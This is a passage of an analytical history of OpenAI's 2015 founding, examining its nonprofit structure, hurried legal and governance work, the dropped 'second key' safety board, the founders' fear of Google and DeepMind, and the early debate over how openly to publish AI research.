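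One reply is that being a nonprofit made it easier to raise money. Donors to a charity can reduce their taxes, as Musk did. Microsoft offered its discount for "nonprofit research", and it might have offered a potential competitor worse terms. Karnofsky's interest also depended on OpenAI staying a nonprofit. The structure helped with recruitment too, because the founders could promise researchers freedom from pressure to make a profit. As late as January 2018, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and told Musk that to keep it, OpenAI must do its best to remain a nonprofit.

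This reply is persuasive for the amounts the founders had in mind in 2015. They wanted about $100 million, and the nonprofit raised more than that. They did not yet know they would want billions, so they didn't think they were giving up much by choosing a nonprofit. Their choice is therefore weaker evidence of selflessness than it looks in hindsight.

OpenAI's nonprofit structure is evidence against the view that its founders started it to get rich. Nobody could own shares in the nonprofit, and its founding papers ruled out organising it for anyone's private gain. The published emails from 2015 show no plan to convert it into a company later, and Brockman's thoughts about becoming a billionaire date from 2017.

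Like the shortage of researchers, the need for donations cannot explain why anyone wanted the laboratory. Altman would have had just as much reason to start it if the work had cost nothing. Musk's role might have been much smaller, however, and he might never have become co-chair.

How much money OpenAI needed also depended on its rivals. Musk chose the $1 billion figure with Google and Facebook in mind, Sutskever compared OpenAI's GPUs with Google's, and Karpathy compared its budget with DeepMind's. A small group studying AI safety could have managed on $27 million a year. The founders needed billions because they wanted to keep up with Google, which would have cost the same whether they feared Google or simply wanted to beat it.

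## Was the founding rushed?

Two hundred days was quick, but the founders were hasty only where they could easily have learned more before deciding. They seem to have been fairly careful about their research plans and the people they hired. They took much less care over who would control the laboratory and its technology, and they announced it before answering several questions about that control.

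### The timetable

Altman sent Musk his fuller plan 30 days after his first email. The founders then discussed the idea at a dinner. OpenAI, in its counterclaims against Musk, says the dinner was in July and was mainly about whether a new AGI project could catch up with DeepMind and keep pace with it. Brockman, in an early blog post, describes what was probably the same dinner but puts it in August. Whichever date is right, the founders asked Sutskever, a leading researcher, the most important practical question before they started recruiting a team.

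The founders also had a research plan before the launch. Farnam Street, which publishes interviews, traces the plan to the Napa gathering and says OpenAI followed it for a decade. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman recalled writing down its three steps in November 2015: reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning, and then gradually learning more complicated things. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that by that November the team was already imagining an AI that would look at a computer screen and use the keyboard and mouse as a person does. A plan that lasted ten years was probably not careless, although steps this general would have been hard to abandon.

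The founders settled the form of the organisation much later. On 20 November, 21 days before the announcement, Altman and Musk still disagreed about its legal structure and its independence from YC, and it didn't yet have its final name. By 22 November Brockman was already sending formal offers. According to the template in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he called them "YCR" offer letters, apparently after YC's research charity, and offered to pay for conferences where staff presented "YC AI work". Some of the first recruits therefore received YCR offers 19 days before they became members of OpenAI's founding team.

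The founders incorporated OpenAI only three days before they announced it. The table shows how the main design decisions had changed by 4 January 2016, when OpenAI adopted its bylaws, the rules for running the organisation.

| Decision | Earlier plans | Position by 4 January 2016 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would govern | Five named people in June; three directors and two outsiders in November | Musk and Altman as co-chairs, and a board of one to seven directors | Partly settled |
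| Who could stop a dangerous release | A separate safety board in October; the directors in November | No special rule in the bylaws | Dropped or postponed |
| Legal form | A foundation, a YC nonprofit, or a company with a parallel nonprofit | An independent nonprofit | Settled |
| Name | YC AI, Freemind, Axon, Cogito and others | OpenAI | Settled |
| How much to publish | A continuing conversation | Open source "when applicable" | Postponed |
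| Terms of Musk's gifts | Musk wanted to discuss governance first | No known written terms | Left open |

### The board and the "second key"

Altman repeatedly proposed a governing group of five. In June he suggested himself, Musk, Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz. In October he proposed a safety board that would start with himself and Musk and might add three members over the following year. By 20 November he wanted a board of directors consisting of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were no longer in the plan, and the published emails don't show that anyone had asked them to serve.

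OpenAI's planned safety board also lost much of its purpose. Altman presumably took the phrase "second key" from missile systems that require two people to each turn a key before a launch. Such a rule gives protection only if the second person can refuse. In October Altman at least proposed a separate body, though its first two members would have been the laboratory's main backers. In November he gave the power to the ordinary directors, so the people responsible for OpenAI's success would also have judged whether its technology was too dangerous to release.

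Altman told Musk that they would write this power into the bylaws and mention it in the researchers' contracts. It isn't in the bylaws that OpenAI later sent to the state of California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Those bylaws gave the board authority over everything OpenAI did and let a majority of the directors at a meeting make decisions. The directors could therefore have stopped a release if they heard about it in time, but the bylaws didn't require anyone to ask them first. The researchers' contracts may have mentioned the power, but they are not among the published documents.

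There was a reasonable case for waiting to design a procedure for keeping technologies private, because OpenAI had nothing dangerous to release in 2015. Brockman told Tech Brew that the defining moment came with GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI decided not to open-source. That was in 2019, so the founders had more than three years after the launch to prepare. On a later, undated mission page, OpenAI still expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private "in the long term".

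OpenAI accepted a legal duty of this kind when it signed the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), ten years after Altman's email about the second key. The board of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides questions of safety and security. The agreement also covers the decisions of a Safety and Security Committee. This arrangement is closer to Altman's October proposal than anything in the 2016 bylaws.

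The two outside directors didn't join quickly either. The registration form that California received in August 2017 lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, who was also OpenAI's president. It doesn't list Sutskever or anyone from outside the organisation. This was 20 months after the launch, so the December timetable can't explain the lack of outside directors.

### A company, a charity or both

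Musk changed his mind about the legal form in about two days. On 20 November, less than two hours after Altman described YC AI, he replied that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Probably on 22 November, he told Altman he wanted an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity exempt from federal income tax.

He had objected to the YC plan because of the researchers' incentives. The convertible cash bonuses he now preferred addressed that objection without requiring a company, so he had a reason for the change. But nobody in the published emails from 2015 compares how much money each structure could raise, or considers what the founders would do if a charity proved unsuitable.

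Those questions mattered because the founders couldn't easily reverse their choice. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that created it, "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its charitable purposes. If OpenAI closed, whatever remained after it had paid its debts would go to another charity or to a government. A company could have given its assets to a charity later, but a charity cannot simply hand its assets to shareholders. The choice of legal structure is the best example of haste in the record. The founders could have asked a lawyer to compare a charity with a company, and a few weeks' thought would have caused little delay if they had started in the summer.

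However, the founders had six months to think about a nonprofit after Altman suggested one in May, so they did not choose it on impulse. The alternative got much less attention. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in the counterclaims that the founders thought a nonprofit alone would serve the mission "for the time being". That phrase helps OpenAI's defence, and none of the 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains it or anything like it.

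OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk at the trial about his early preference for a company. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* that Musk complained the questions were "designed to trick me". He agreed that the founders had formed OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Brockman told Stratechery that the idea of a nonprofit was Altman's and that starting that way "made perfect sense". Brockman saw no other way OpenAI could have reached its present position, but as its president he would be inclined to defend the route it took.

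### What the founders filed on 8 December

The judge and The Verge quote OpenAI's purpose differently. The original certificate, filed in 2015, matches the judge's version, which is about funding work on AI. OpenAI (2025) said in its motion that it adopted the clause about AGI benefiting all of humanity in April 2020. Field's article in The Verge listed that later wording under the 2015 filing.

The founders therefore did not mention AGI in the purpose clause, although Altman had made it the mission in his June plan. They wrote that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In 2020 OpenAI loosened this to a promise to "distribute" the technology.

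The first documents show some signs of hurried drafting. OpenAI's stated purpose, to provide funding, suits a grant-making foundation better than a laboratory that does its own research, and the bylaws include a whole article on grants. Under the certificate, OpenAI "shall not have any members", but the bylaws the founders adopted less than four weeks later made every director a member and let only members elect or remove directors. Anyone who compared the two documents should have noticed the contradiction, though it probably had little effect, because the members and the directors were the same people.

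The founders also revised the announcement in the last three days before the launch. On 8 December, Musk and Altman both wrote about spreading AI "as broadly as possible". In the version that the Future of Life Institute copied on launch day, the wording was "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and the sentence no longer included Altman's phrase about AI in the hands of the few. The founders also replaced the admission that the pay was low with a statement that the work was difficult. Adding "safely" was an important improvement because it gave OpenAI a reason to withhold dangerous technology.

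They chose the name just as quickly. Altman suggested a name related to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, and Musk liked the idea as long as it wasn't "too ominous". He wanted to avoid any reference to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because that would sound as if they were replacing humans. The name "OpenAI" was on the certificate five days after he proposed "Open AI Institute".

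The name "OpenAI" suggested a promise that the founders hadn't defined. In June, Altman had planned only an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. Sutskever offered a definition 22 days after the launch, when he answered Hassabis's warning by saying that "open" meant sharing the benefits of AI and that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. He may have believed this already, but a few conversations with people who studied AI safety would have given the founders Hassabis's arguments before they chose the name.

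OpenAI's public position did not become clearer with time, though. According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the tax authorities in 2016 that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission". It probably did so in its September application for tax exemption, eight months after Sutskever's email. It also told them it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property.

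### Donations through YC Org

OpenAI launched before it had finished the paperwork it needed as a charity.

| Step | Date | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adopts its bylaws | 4 January 2016 | 24 |
| OpenAI receives its first assets | 7 January 2016 | 27 |
| OpenAI applies for federal tax exemption | 1 September 2016 | 265 |
| The tax authorities grant the exemption | 3 November 2016 | 328 |
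| California receives OpenAI's registration as a charity | 28 August 2017 | 626 |

OpenAI could own money and property from the start, but its donors wanted tax deductions, and it did not yet have its own tax exemption. It therefore used YC Org as a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a new project and passes the money on. According to the ruling reproduced by FindLaw, OpenAI told Musk to donate this way, and YC Org assured him beforehand that it would be able to pay OpenAI. Musk's first donations went to a YC charity even though he had insisted that the laboratory be independent of YC.

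OpenAI caused most of the delay itself. It applied for the tax exemption almost nine months after incorporating, and the tax authorities took only nine weeks to approve it. They backdated the exemption to 8 December 2015, which limited the harm. OpenAI was also nearly 19 months late in registering with California, which required registration within 30 days of OpenAI receiving its first assets. Postponing the launch by a month or two would probably not have helped, since the founders neglected the paperwork for far longer than that after the launch.

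### Why 11 December?

Nobody explains in the published emails why the founders chose that date. DeepMind's scientific progress is the weakest explanation, because nobody in the emails from before the launch mentions a new DeepMind result or argues that OpenAI must open before DeepMind achieves something. Musk demanded "a high sense of urgency" on 19 February 2016, 70 days after the announcement. He wanted OpenAI to produce something significant within six to nine months, but he also told his colleagues not to "rush out and hire weak talent".

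The expected DeepMind counteroffers that Altman reported can't have set the date either, because he heard about them only that morning. The announcement may even have prompted them, since DeepMind could bid for the team only when it knew who was leaving, and OpenAI was about to publish their names. But the founders may have expected such bids for weeks and planned accordingly.

The NIPS conference is a more plausible influence. Machine-learning researchers from around the world were meeting there that week, and the founders wanted them to hear about OpenAI. According to Altman, DeepMind was also approaching OpenAI's recruits there. Either would have been a good reason to announce before the conference ended. The coincidence is suggestive, but nobody mentioned the conference when discussing the timing.

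Start-up habits probably mattered too. Brockman told Stratechery that he and his colleagues at Stripe once stayed up all night to finish a connection to the credit-card networks. They had expected it to take nine months, and missing the deadline by a day would have delayed them by another month. "As a startup, every day matters," he said. He had learned to work this way before he had any reason to worry about DeepMind. Altman, whose firm invested in start-ups, likely had similar instincts.

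The job offers most likely determined the date. Once Brockman began sending them in November, other employers were bound to hear of the project, and each week of delay gave them more time to respond. If so, DeepMind influenced the date mainly because it might keep or hire the people OpenAI wanted. Fear that it would soon build AGI probably mattered much less.

### Could they have waited?

The best argument for launching in December is that a delay might have broken up the team. Sutskever committed only on launch day. Waiting two more months would have given Google more time to change his mind, and losing him might have led the other recruits to reconsider. A contradiction between the certificate and the bylaws was a minor problem compared with that risk.

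This argument justifies hiring quickly, but it doesn't explain why the founders left so much of the legal work until the end. Altman sent Musk his first governance plan on 24 June and the YC AI plan on 20 November, about five months later. The founders could have asked lawyers to draft bylaws and compare legal structures during that time without delaying any job offers. YC's charity might also have employed the team for a few months while the founders finished the work. Musk would probably have objected, because he didn't want the laboratory to operate under YC, but he might have tolerated it temporarily.

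The founders may have done more in those months than the published emails show. But Altman and Musk still disagreed about basic governance questions on 20 November, so the founders are unlikely to have reached detailed conclusions about governance by then.

The founders may also have had a reason to avoid discussing who would control AGI. The question divided them in 2017, and a serious discussion of it in 2015 could have divided them before they had hired anyone. Leaving it vague would have let them all join an organisation that each imagined a little differently. If so, a longer founding might have produced a better constitution, but it might equally have produced no OpenAI, or one without Musk.

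### Would more time have prevented the later troubles?

The clearest test is the dispute over whether Musk attached conditions to his gifts. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted gifts. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers called whether he had created a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360. In January 2026 she found enough evidence on both sides to let a jury decide whether he had attached conditions.

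A short written agreement could have prevented much of this argument, and the founders could have drafted one without postponing the launch. Musk had called governance "critical" in October 2015, and he had lawyers and plenty of money. He made his last payment in September 2020, so he had almost five years to put his conditions in writing.

The arrangement with YC Org made matters worse, because Musk gave up control of the money under his agreement with the charity. But after OpenAI received its tax exemption, he donated through funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity on similar terms. Even if OpenAI had been able to accept his money directly from the start, he might have used those funds for their tax advantages.

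The weak board can more plausibly be blamed on the launch. In January 2018 Musk complained that the "current board situation is very weak" and wanted "highly credible people" to join. He had been co-chair for two years, so he shared the responsibility. A few extra months would probably not have brought in the missing outsiders, given that 20 months did not. But before the launch Musk could have refused to fund OpenAI until it had found them. Afterwards the founders had a laboratory to run and much less reason to finish recruiting the board.

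They had also given the board sole power, under the 2016 bylaws, to choose and remove directors, so no outsider could settle a serious quarrel within the board. Such a quarrel came in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman. Brockman told Stratechery that the main cause was interpersonal tension that OpenAI hadn't dealt with early enough. An independent body might have helped to contain that tension, though better rules would not have removed it.

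The shortage of capital is the hardest problem to blame on a rushed founding. The founders did not realise how much computing power they would need until 2017, so they still would not have known if they had delayed the founding until the spring of 2016.

OpenAI moved much more slowly when it created its for-profit company. It had announced the nonprofit three days after registering it, but it registered the for-profit on 19 September 2018 and announced it 173 days later. Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms before the registration, and the board had spent much of the year considering the change, but Musk still sued over it.

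## Was the fear justified, and what else could the founders have done?

The founders had good reason to hurry and to accept an untidy organisation if Google was close to building AGI in 2015, but if AGI was many years away, they had time to try something other than a rival laboratory. We can only partly judge their decision by what happened later, because they had to act on what they could know then and because OpenAI itself changed the outcome they were trying to predict.

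### What the founders could have known in 2015

Google was willing to pay for a lead in AI. Metz, Weise and colleagues reported in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that Geoffrey Hinton and his two students auctioned their services to the big technology companies late in 2012. The three stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google. Just over a year later, Google bought DeepMind for $650 million.

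Musk later cited these purchases as a reason for his alarm. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Google had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world", according to Fortune (2023). That was surely an exaggeration. In the 2012 auction, Microsoft had bid at least $37 million and the Chinese company Baidu had stayed in until the end. Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind. By 2015 it was clear that Google was ahead and that several rich companies were determined to catch up.

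Musk knew more about DeepMind than most outsiders because he had invested in it, and he may have helped Google find it. According to *The control key* (2023), an article by Isaacson in Time, Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after Hassabis first warned him about AI. In a *Book review* on LessWrong, the reviewer takes from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), that Musk's boasting to Page about his investment possibly helped prompt Google's purchase.

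It was much harder to know how close anyone was to AGI. DeepMind had become famous for a system that learned to play old Atari video games, which is far from most intellectual work. But experts were poor judges of how fast the field was moving. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, most researchers had thought such a win was still ten years off, according to Metz and colleagues. If experts could be that wrong about a board game, the founders could not safely rely on them to say that AGI was distant, but the founders also had no good evidence that it was near.

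### Musk's forecast of February 2016

On 19 February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" increased every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% in two to three years, though it might not pass 50%.

It isn't clear what he was predicting. He may have meant that DeepMind had more than a 10% chance of building AGI by about the beginning of 2019, or that by 2019 a sensible observer would give DeepMind more than a 10% chance of building it eventually. The second claim is much weaker and could easily have been true.

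DeepMind's lack of AGI in 2019 is only weak evidence against even the bolder prediction, because Musk's 10% chance of AGI implied a 90% chance of no AGI. A sceptic who put the chance of AGI at 1% would have thought that outcome 99% likely. Someone who had trusted the two equally should afterwards trust the sceptic only slightly more, by 52% to 48% (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52). If Musk had said 50%, the split would have been 66% to 34% in the sceptic's favour.

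Because the outcome is such weak evidence, Musk's reasons are a better basis for judging the forecast. He pointed to DeepMind's resources. He was also surprised that AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts", which didn't sound very hard to him. He thought linking many neural networks together was probably a large part of the answer.

Sutskever replied about ten hours later that solving concepts would not be enough, because AI systems also had to learn from unlabelled data, apply what they had learned in one task to another, and keep learning throughout their lives. They were also "doing pretty badly with language". He wrote that nobody could build AGI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that computers might also be too slow. He gave no probability of his own but expected significant progress in the coming years.

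Sutskever was the better judge of the science. Language turned out to need years of work, and one of the missing ideas arrived only in 2017, when researchers at Google described the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. That partly supports Musk, who had expected important advances from Google. But Google published the idea, which a company determined to keep AGI to itself would not have done, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

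The founders' fear of DeepMind outlasted the period Musk named. On 26 December 2018, Musk wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", according to Internal Tech Emails. In October 2020, Altman wrote that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3. According to Mallaby's reviewer, DeepMind had underestimated around 2019 how much AI models improve as they get bigger, and had fallen behind for a while. So Altman may have overestimated DeepMind just as OpenAI was overtaking it, although he may also have been making a case for more money.

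None of this means the founders were foolish to act on a 10% chance. People insure their houses against much less likely disasters. But building a second AGI laboratory makes sense as a response only if it removes more danger than it adds.

### Where Google stands in late 2026

In August 2026 Google seemed to be losing. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported that the company's next flagship model was months late, and that it had lost one of the leaders of its Gemini models to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. The research firm SemiAnalysis said Google's odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero", according to a podcast transcript from The Verge, *Does Google even want to win at AI?*

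Google recovered within three months. On 30 September its newest model tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). By 28 October that model's successor ranked first, according to the same testing firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Google released a slightly better model, but it came third behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

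So Google is one of three leading developers and doesn't dominate the other two. It still has great advantages, including more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, according to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. The founders feared what would happen when somebody built AGI, which may not have been built yet. Hassabis told his staff in August that AGI felt "close at hand", in a message that Google published as part of *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

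These events count most against the assumption in Altman's first email that whoever developed the technology first would have a lasting say over how people used it. In the autumn of 2026, the lead changed hands within weeks. AGI could be different if it let its owner do research much faster than everyone else, but the founders didn't make this argument in their 2015 emails.

Google's lack of a monopoly today also doesn't show that the founders were wrong to expect one, because they spent years trying to prevent Google from dominating and may have partly succeeded.

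### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's founders worried about Google's control before OpenAI's founders did. When they sold the company to Google, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it built. Metz and colleagues reported that Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but wouldn't accept these conditions.

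DeepMind's safety board first met on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX. The guests included Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In Mallaby's account of Hassabis's side, quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, DeepMind invited the two men "in good faith", and they used what they heard about its plans "to double-cross him".

The emails show that Musk did not get the idea of a rival laboratory from his meeting with DeepMind's board. Altman had proposed one 81 days earlier, and Musk had agreed to its mission, size and governing group on 24 June, 51 days before the meeting. Musk may still have learned something useful about DeepMind's research there, or come away more worried, but we can't tell from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which has no messages from the weeks around the meeting.

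But the same dates strengthen Hassabis's complaint. Musk attended a confidential discussion of a company's plans for AGI after agreeing to help govern a laboratory whose goal was to create "the first general AI". Hassabis later felt double-crossed, so Musk probably hadn't told him about the agreement. Hoffman's position is less clear, because Altman didn't name him in the June plan, though Hoffman later joined OpenAI's board.

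Mallaby also suggests a less noble reason for Musk's behaviour. He writes that Musk was still bitter that DeepMind had rejected his attempt to buy it in early 2014, and that if Musk couldn't build AI himself, "he wanted nobody to do so". The bitterness is plausible, but Musk then paid other people to build AI, which fits badly with the second claim. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for the book, and Hassabis had his own reasons to see OpenAI as a betrayal.

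### Could DeepMind's safety board have restrained Google?

Musk could have tried to influence DeepMind from the position he already had instead of helping to start a competitor. He would have given up almost nothing. He would have heard about DeepMind's plans and dealt with someone who took the dangers seriously, since Hassabis had been the first to persuade him that AI might destroy humanity. Musk would also have avoided the conflict of interest that made Hassabis so angry.

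This option is weak because a board can only restrain a company that has to obey it. Google owned all of DeepMind, and Musk no longer had a stake. A few board members who met occasionally and depended on DeepMind for information would have struggled to stop Google from using a system worth billions of dollars.

Later events suggest that this objection was right. DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to win independent governance from Google, an effort called Project Mario. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021, and DeepMind remained a subsidiary. Its leaders would have had little reason to keep seeking independence if the promised board had given them enough protection.

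Google has since tightened its control. It merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. When Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive in August 2026, Google didn't give the title to his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google has also weakened the pledge against military use, according to The Verge. Hassabis had signed a public letter against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, so he probably didn't want this change.

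The worry that nobody outside Google could control what it did with DeepMind's technology was therefore sound. People inside DeepMind shared it and failed to secure that control, despite having far more bargaining power than Musk. But their failure came after OpenAI's founding. In August 2015 the founders knew only that Google had made promises, and they could have asked DeepMind what powers the board would have. Their case for a separate laboratory would have been stronger if the answer was vague and weaker if it was a binding guarantee.

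The fear that Google would deliberately use AGI to dominate the world has less support. Mallaby describes tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017, and his reviewer got the impression that Pichai was "a bit myopic" about AI's potential. A chief executive who underrates a technology is unlikely to be planning to dominate the world with it. He might still be careless with it or put profits ahead of caution, but those are ordinary corporate failings, and OpenAI was not immune to them. Its proposed safety board disappeared from its plans before it launched.

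### One joint project

Hassabis wanted AI's best developers to work together. Mallaby writes that Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton", here meaning a single project with no serious competitors, gave the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on creating superintelligence safely. He talked about the idea from time to time and compared it to the secret wartime camp in New Mexico where scientists built the atomic bomb.

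Unlike scientists at two competing laboratories, those in such a project could stop and test a dangerous system for as long as they liked, because nobody else would be about to release one. They could also share everything they learned about safety without helping a rival.

The obvious objection is that whoever ran the project would have enormous power. Musk raised it in February 2016, when he complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was unfair to suggest that Hassabis wanted the power for its own sake, but he had understood the plan correctly. A single project is safe only if its leaders are trustworthy or somebody can remove them, and Google's refusal to give up control of DeepMind is a reason to doubt that anyone could have removed them.

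Altman's proposal was similar to Hassabis's. Altman also wanted a "Manhattan Project for AI", and he hoped to attract many of the 50 or so best researchers. If he had fully succeeded, the result would have been something like Hassabis's single project with a nonprofit in charge instead of Google, so to that extent they disagreed about who should own it.

OpenAI's founders could have joined forces with DeepMind only if DeepMind had left Google or the founders had trusted Google. Neither was likely in 2015. Hassabis had chosen Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, according to the *Book review*, and Altman was then planning only a very small laboratory. Facebook and Baidu would also have had to stay out of the contest or join the project, and they had no obvious reason to do either.

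Still, the founders don't seem to have explored a more modest agreement. They could have asked DeepMind to share safety research, for instance, or to let outsiders inspect its most powerful systems. Brockman told Musk in November that he hoped to "collaborate widely", but in the published emails from that year nobody suggests approaching Hassabis. By the time Hassabis wrote to Musk in January 2016, the two laboratories had competed for Sutskever.

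### The letter on regulation

Altman had another option almost ready, a public letter on regulation. On 24 June 2015 he put off releasing it until the laboratory was under way. He planned to add a message saying that, now that they were running a laboratory, he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter.

There were good reasons to release the letter first. Regulation could bind Google, Facebook and every later developer, not just the founders' own laboratory. Altman would also have been more credible proposing rules before he helped to found an AI laboratory. Afterwards, people could reasonably wonder whether he was proposing them because they would affect his competitors.

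However, it isn't obvious what a government could usefully have regulated in 2015. Nobody had a system that seemed dangerous, and there was no agreement on how to recognise one. American rules wouldn't have bound Baidu. Altman was also an investor with no record in AI, so he may have been right that politicians and researchers would take him more seriously after he had recruited some leading scientists.

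These are reasons to expect little from the letter, but weaker reasons to postpone it, since publishing it would not have delayed hiring researchers. The founders could have pursued it alongside the laboratory more easily than any of the other alternatives. None of the later emails from 2015 in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* mentions the letter again.

### Paying for safety research

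Musk could also have kept funding research on making AI safe without funding work to make it more powerful, as he did with his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. The $133.2 million that donors gave OpenAI by 2020 would have covered 13 more gifts of that size.

This approach is attractive because it doesn't require guessing who will build AGI. If researchers find a reliable way to keep a powerful system under control, Google and everyone else can use it. The approach also avoids giving existing developers a new competitor to worry about.

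But safety research helps only if developers use it, and a donor to an institute has no say in whether Google does. Research on the systems of 2015 might also have been of limited use for the very different systems that came later. People who work at a leading laboratory can study the newest systems and argue against releasing them. The writer Scott Alexander thought similar reasoning might explain OpenAI. From talking to people in the field, he had the impression that careless developers were moving too fast for careful ones to keep up. If so, he wrote, OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation", a risky attempt to get ahead so that at least some safety research could be done.

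Safety research would also have done little to stop one company from controlling AGI. A new laboratory could do more, if it actually shared the power. The founders planned to do so by being open, and critics attacked that plan within a week.

### How open should OpenAI have been?

When OpenAI launched, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy, in a joint interview with Musk, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs in different hands would probably restrain the occasional bad actor. He thought one AI vastly more powerful than anything else would be far more dangerous, since nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

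Alexander replied on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong person. "Dr. Evil" couldn't use a superintelligent AI for evil unless he could control it, and nobody knew how to do that. Alexander was more afraid of "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first and doesn't bother with safety, while "Dr. Good" tests his AI for as long as it takes.

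Dr. Amoral would win a fair contest, because Dr. Good takes time to test. Alexander had hoped the contest would be unfair, since the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good. Openness would destroy that advantage. If Dr. Good published his discoveries while still testing, Dr. Amoral could download them and switch the system on, so the most careless person in the world would decide how fast AI developed.

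Alexander accepted that openness made sense in some circumstances, depending on how quickly AI would improve once it approached human ability and how hard it would be to control. A very sudden improvement is called a hard takeoff.

| | AI improves gradually | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control | Openness stops one owner from gaining too much power | Openness gives a malicious user a dangerous weapon |
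| AI is hard to control | Careless developers set the pace, but others have some time to react | A careless developer can cause a catastrophe before anyone has finished testing |

He said little about the case where AI improves gradually but is hard to control, which is arguably closest to what has happened so far. But he used the other cases to pose a dilemma for anyone who feared Google. If AI improved gradually, a company that became too powerful would face competitors, as Microsoft had, and governments could regulate it or break it up. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to respond, and publishing the research would then be reckless. Either way, he concluded, the founders had not explained why one company controlling AI would be bad enough to justify making a catastrophe more likely. Even a world ruled by Page seemed to him much better than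 human extinction.

The dilemma is powerful, but it leaves out the possibility that AI could improve slowly enough for people to study it and still quickly enough for a company to entrench itself before a government acted. Alexander was also rather confident in governments, which usually take a long time to break up a large company. But he was right that the founders had said much more about who would own AGI than about how anyone would control it.

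Hassabis recommended the essay to Musk on 2 January 2016. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem", and that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger to the world. His argument was serious, even though he had a stake in the matter. DeepMind's work was mostly private, and he had just lost researchers to OpenAI.

Musk forwarded the email within minutes, and Sutskever answered 48 minutes later. He agreed with Alexander that openness would be dangerous if there was a hard takeoff, if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, and if someone unscrupulous had an overwhelming amount of hardware. He proposed sharing the science for now and becoming less open as AGI came closer. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, so the founders had dealt with the most serious published criticism of their plan in less than an hour. Musk seems not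 to have asked anyone outside OpenAI for an opinion, and the published emails contain no answer to Hassabis.

Sutskever's position was reasonable if AI improved gradually. OpenAI's early papers weren't dangerous, and publishing them brought in good researchers and helped outsiders check its work. He and his colleagues could stop when the risks grew. But his position was a poor answer to a hard takeoff, the case Alexander feared most, because there might be no warning that it was time to stop, and nobody can withdraw an idea after publishing it. The plan also left the decision to OpenAI, which would have commercial and safety reasons for secrecy at about the same time, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which had motivated it.

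It also differed from what Altman had told Levy a few weeks earlier. But OpenAI didn't hide the qualification for long. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the answer. OpenAI has since cited Sutskever's email as proof that Musk never understood the mission to include open-sourcing AGI.

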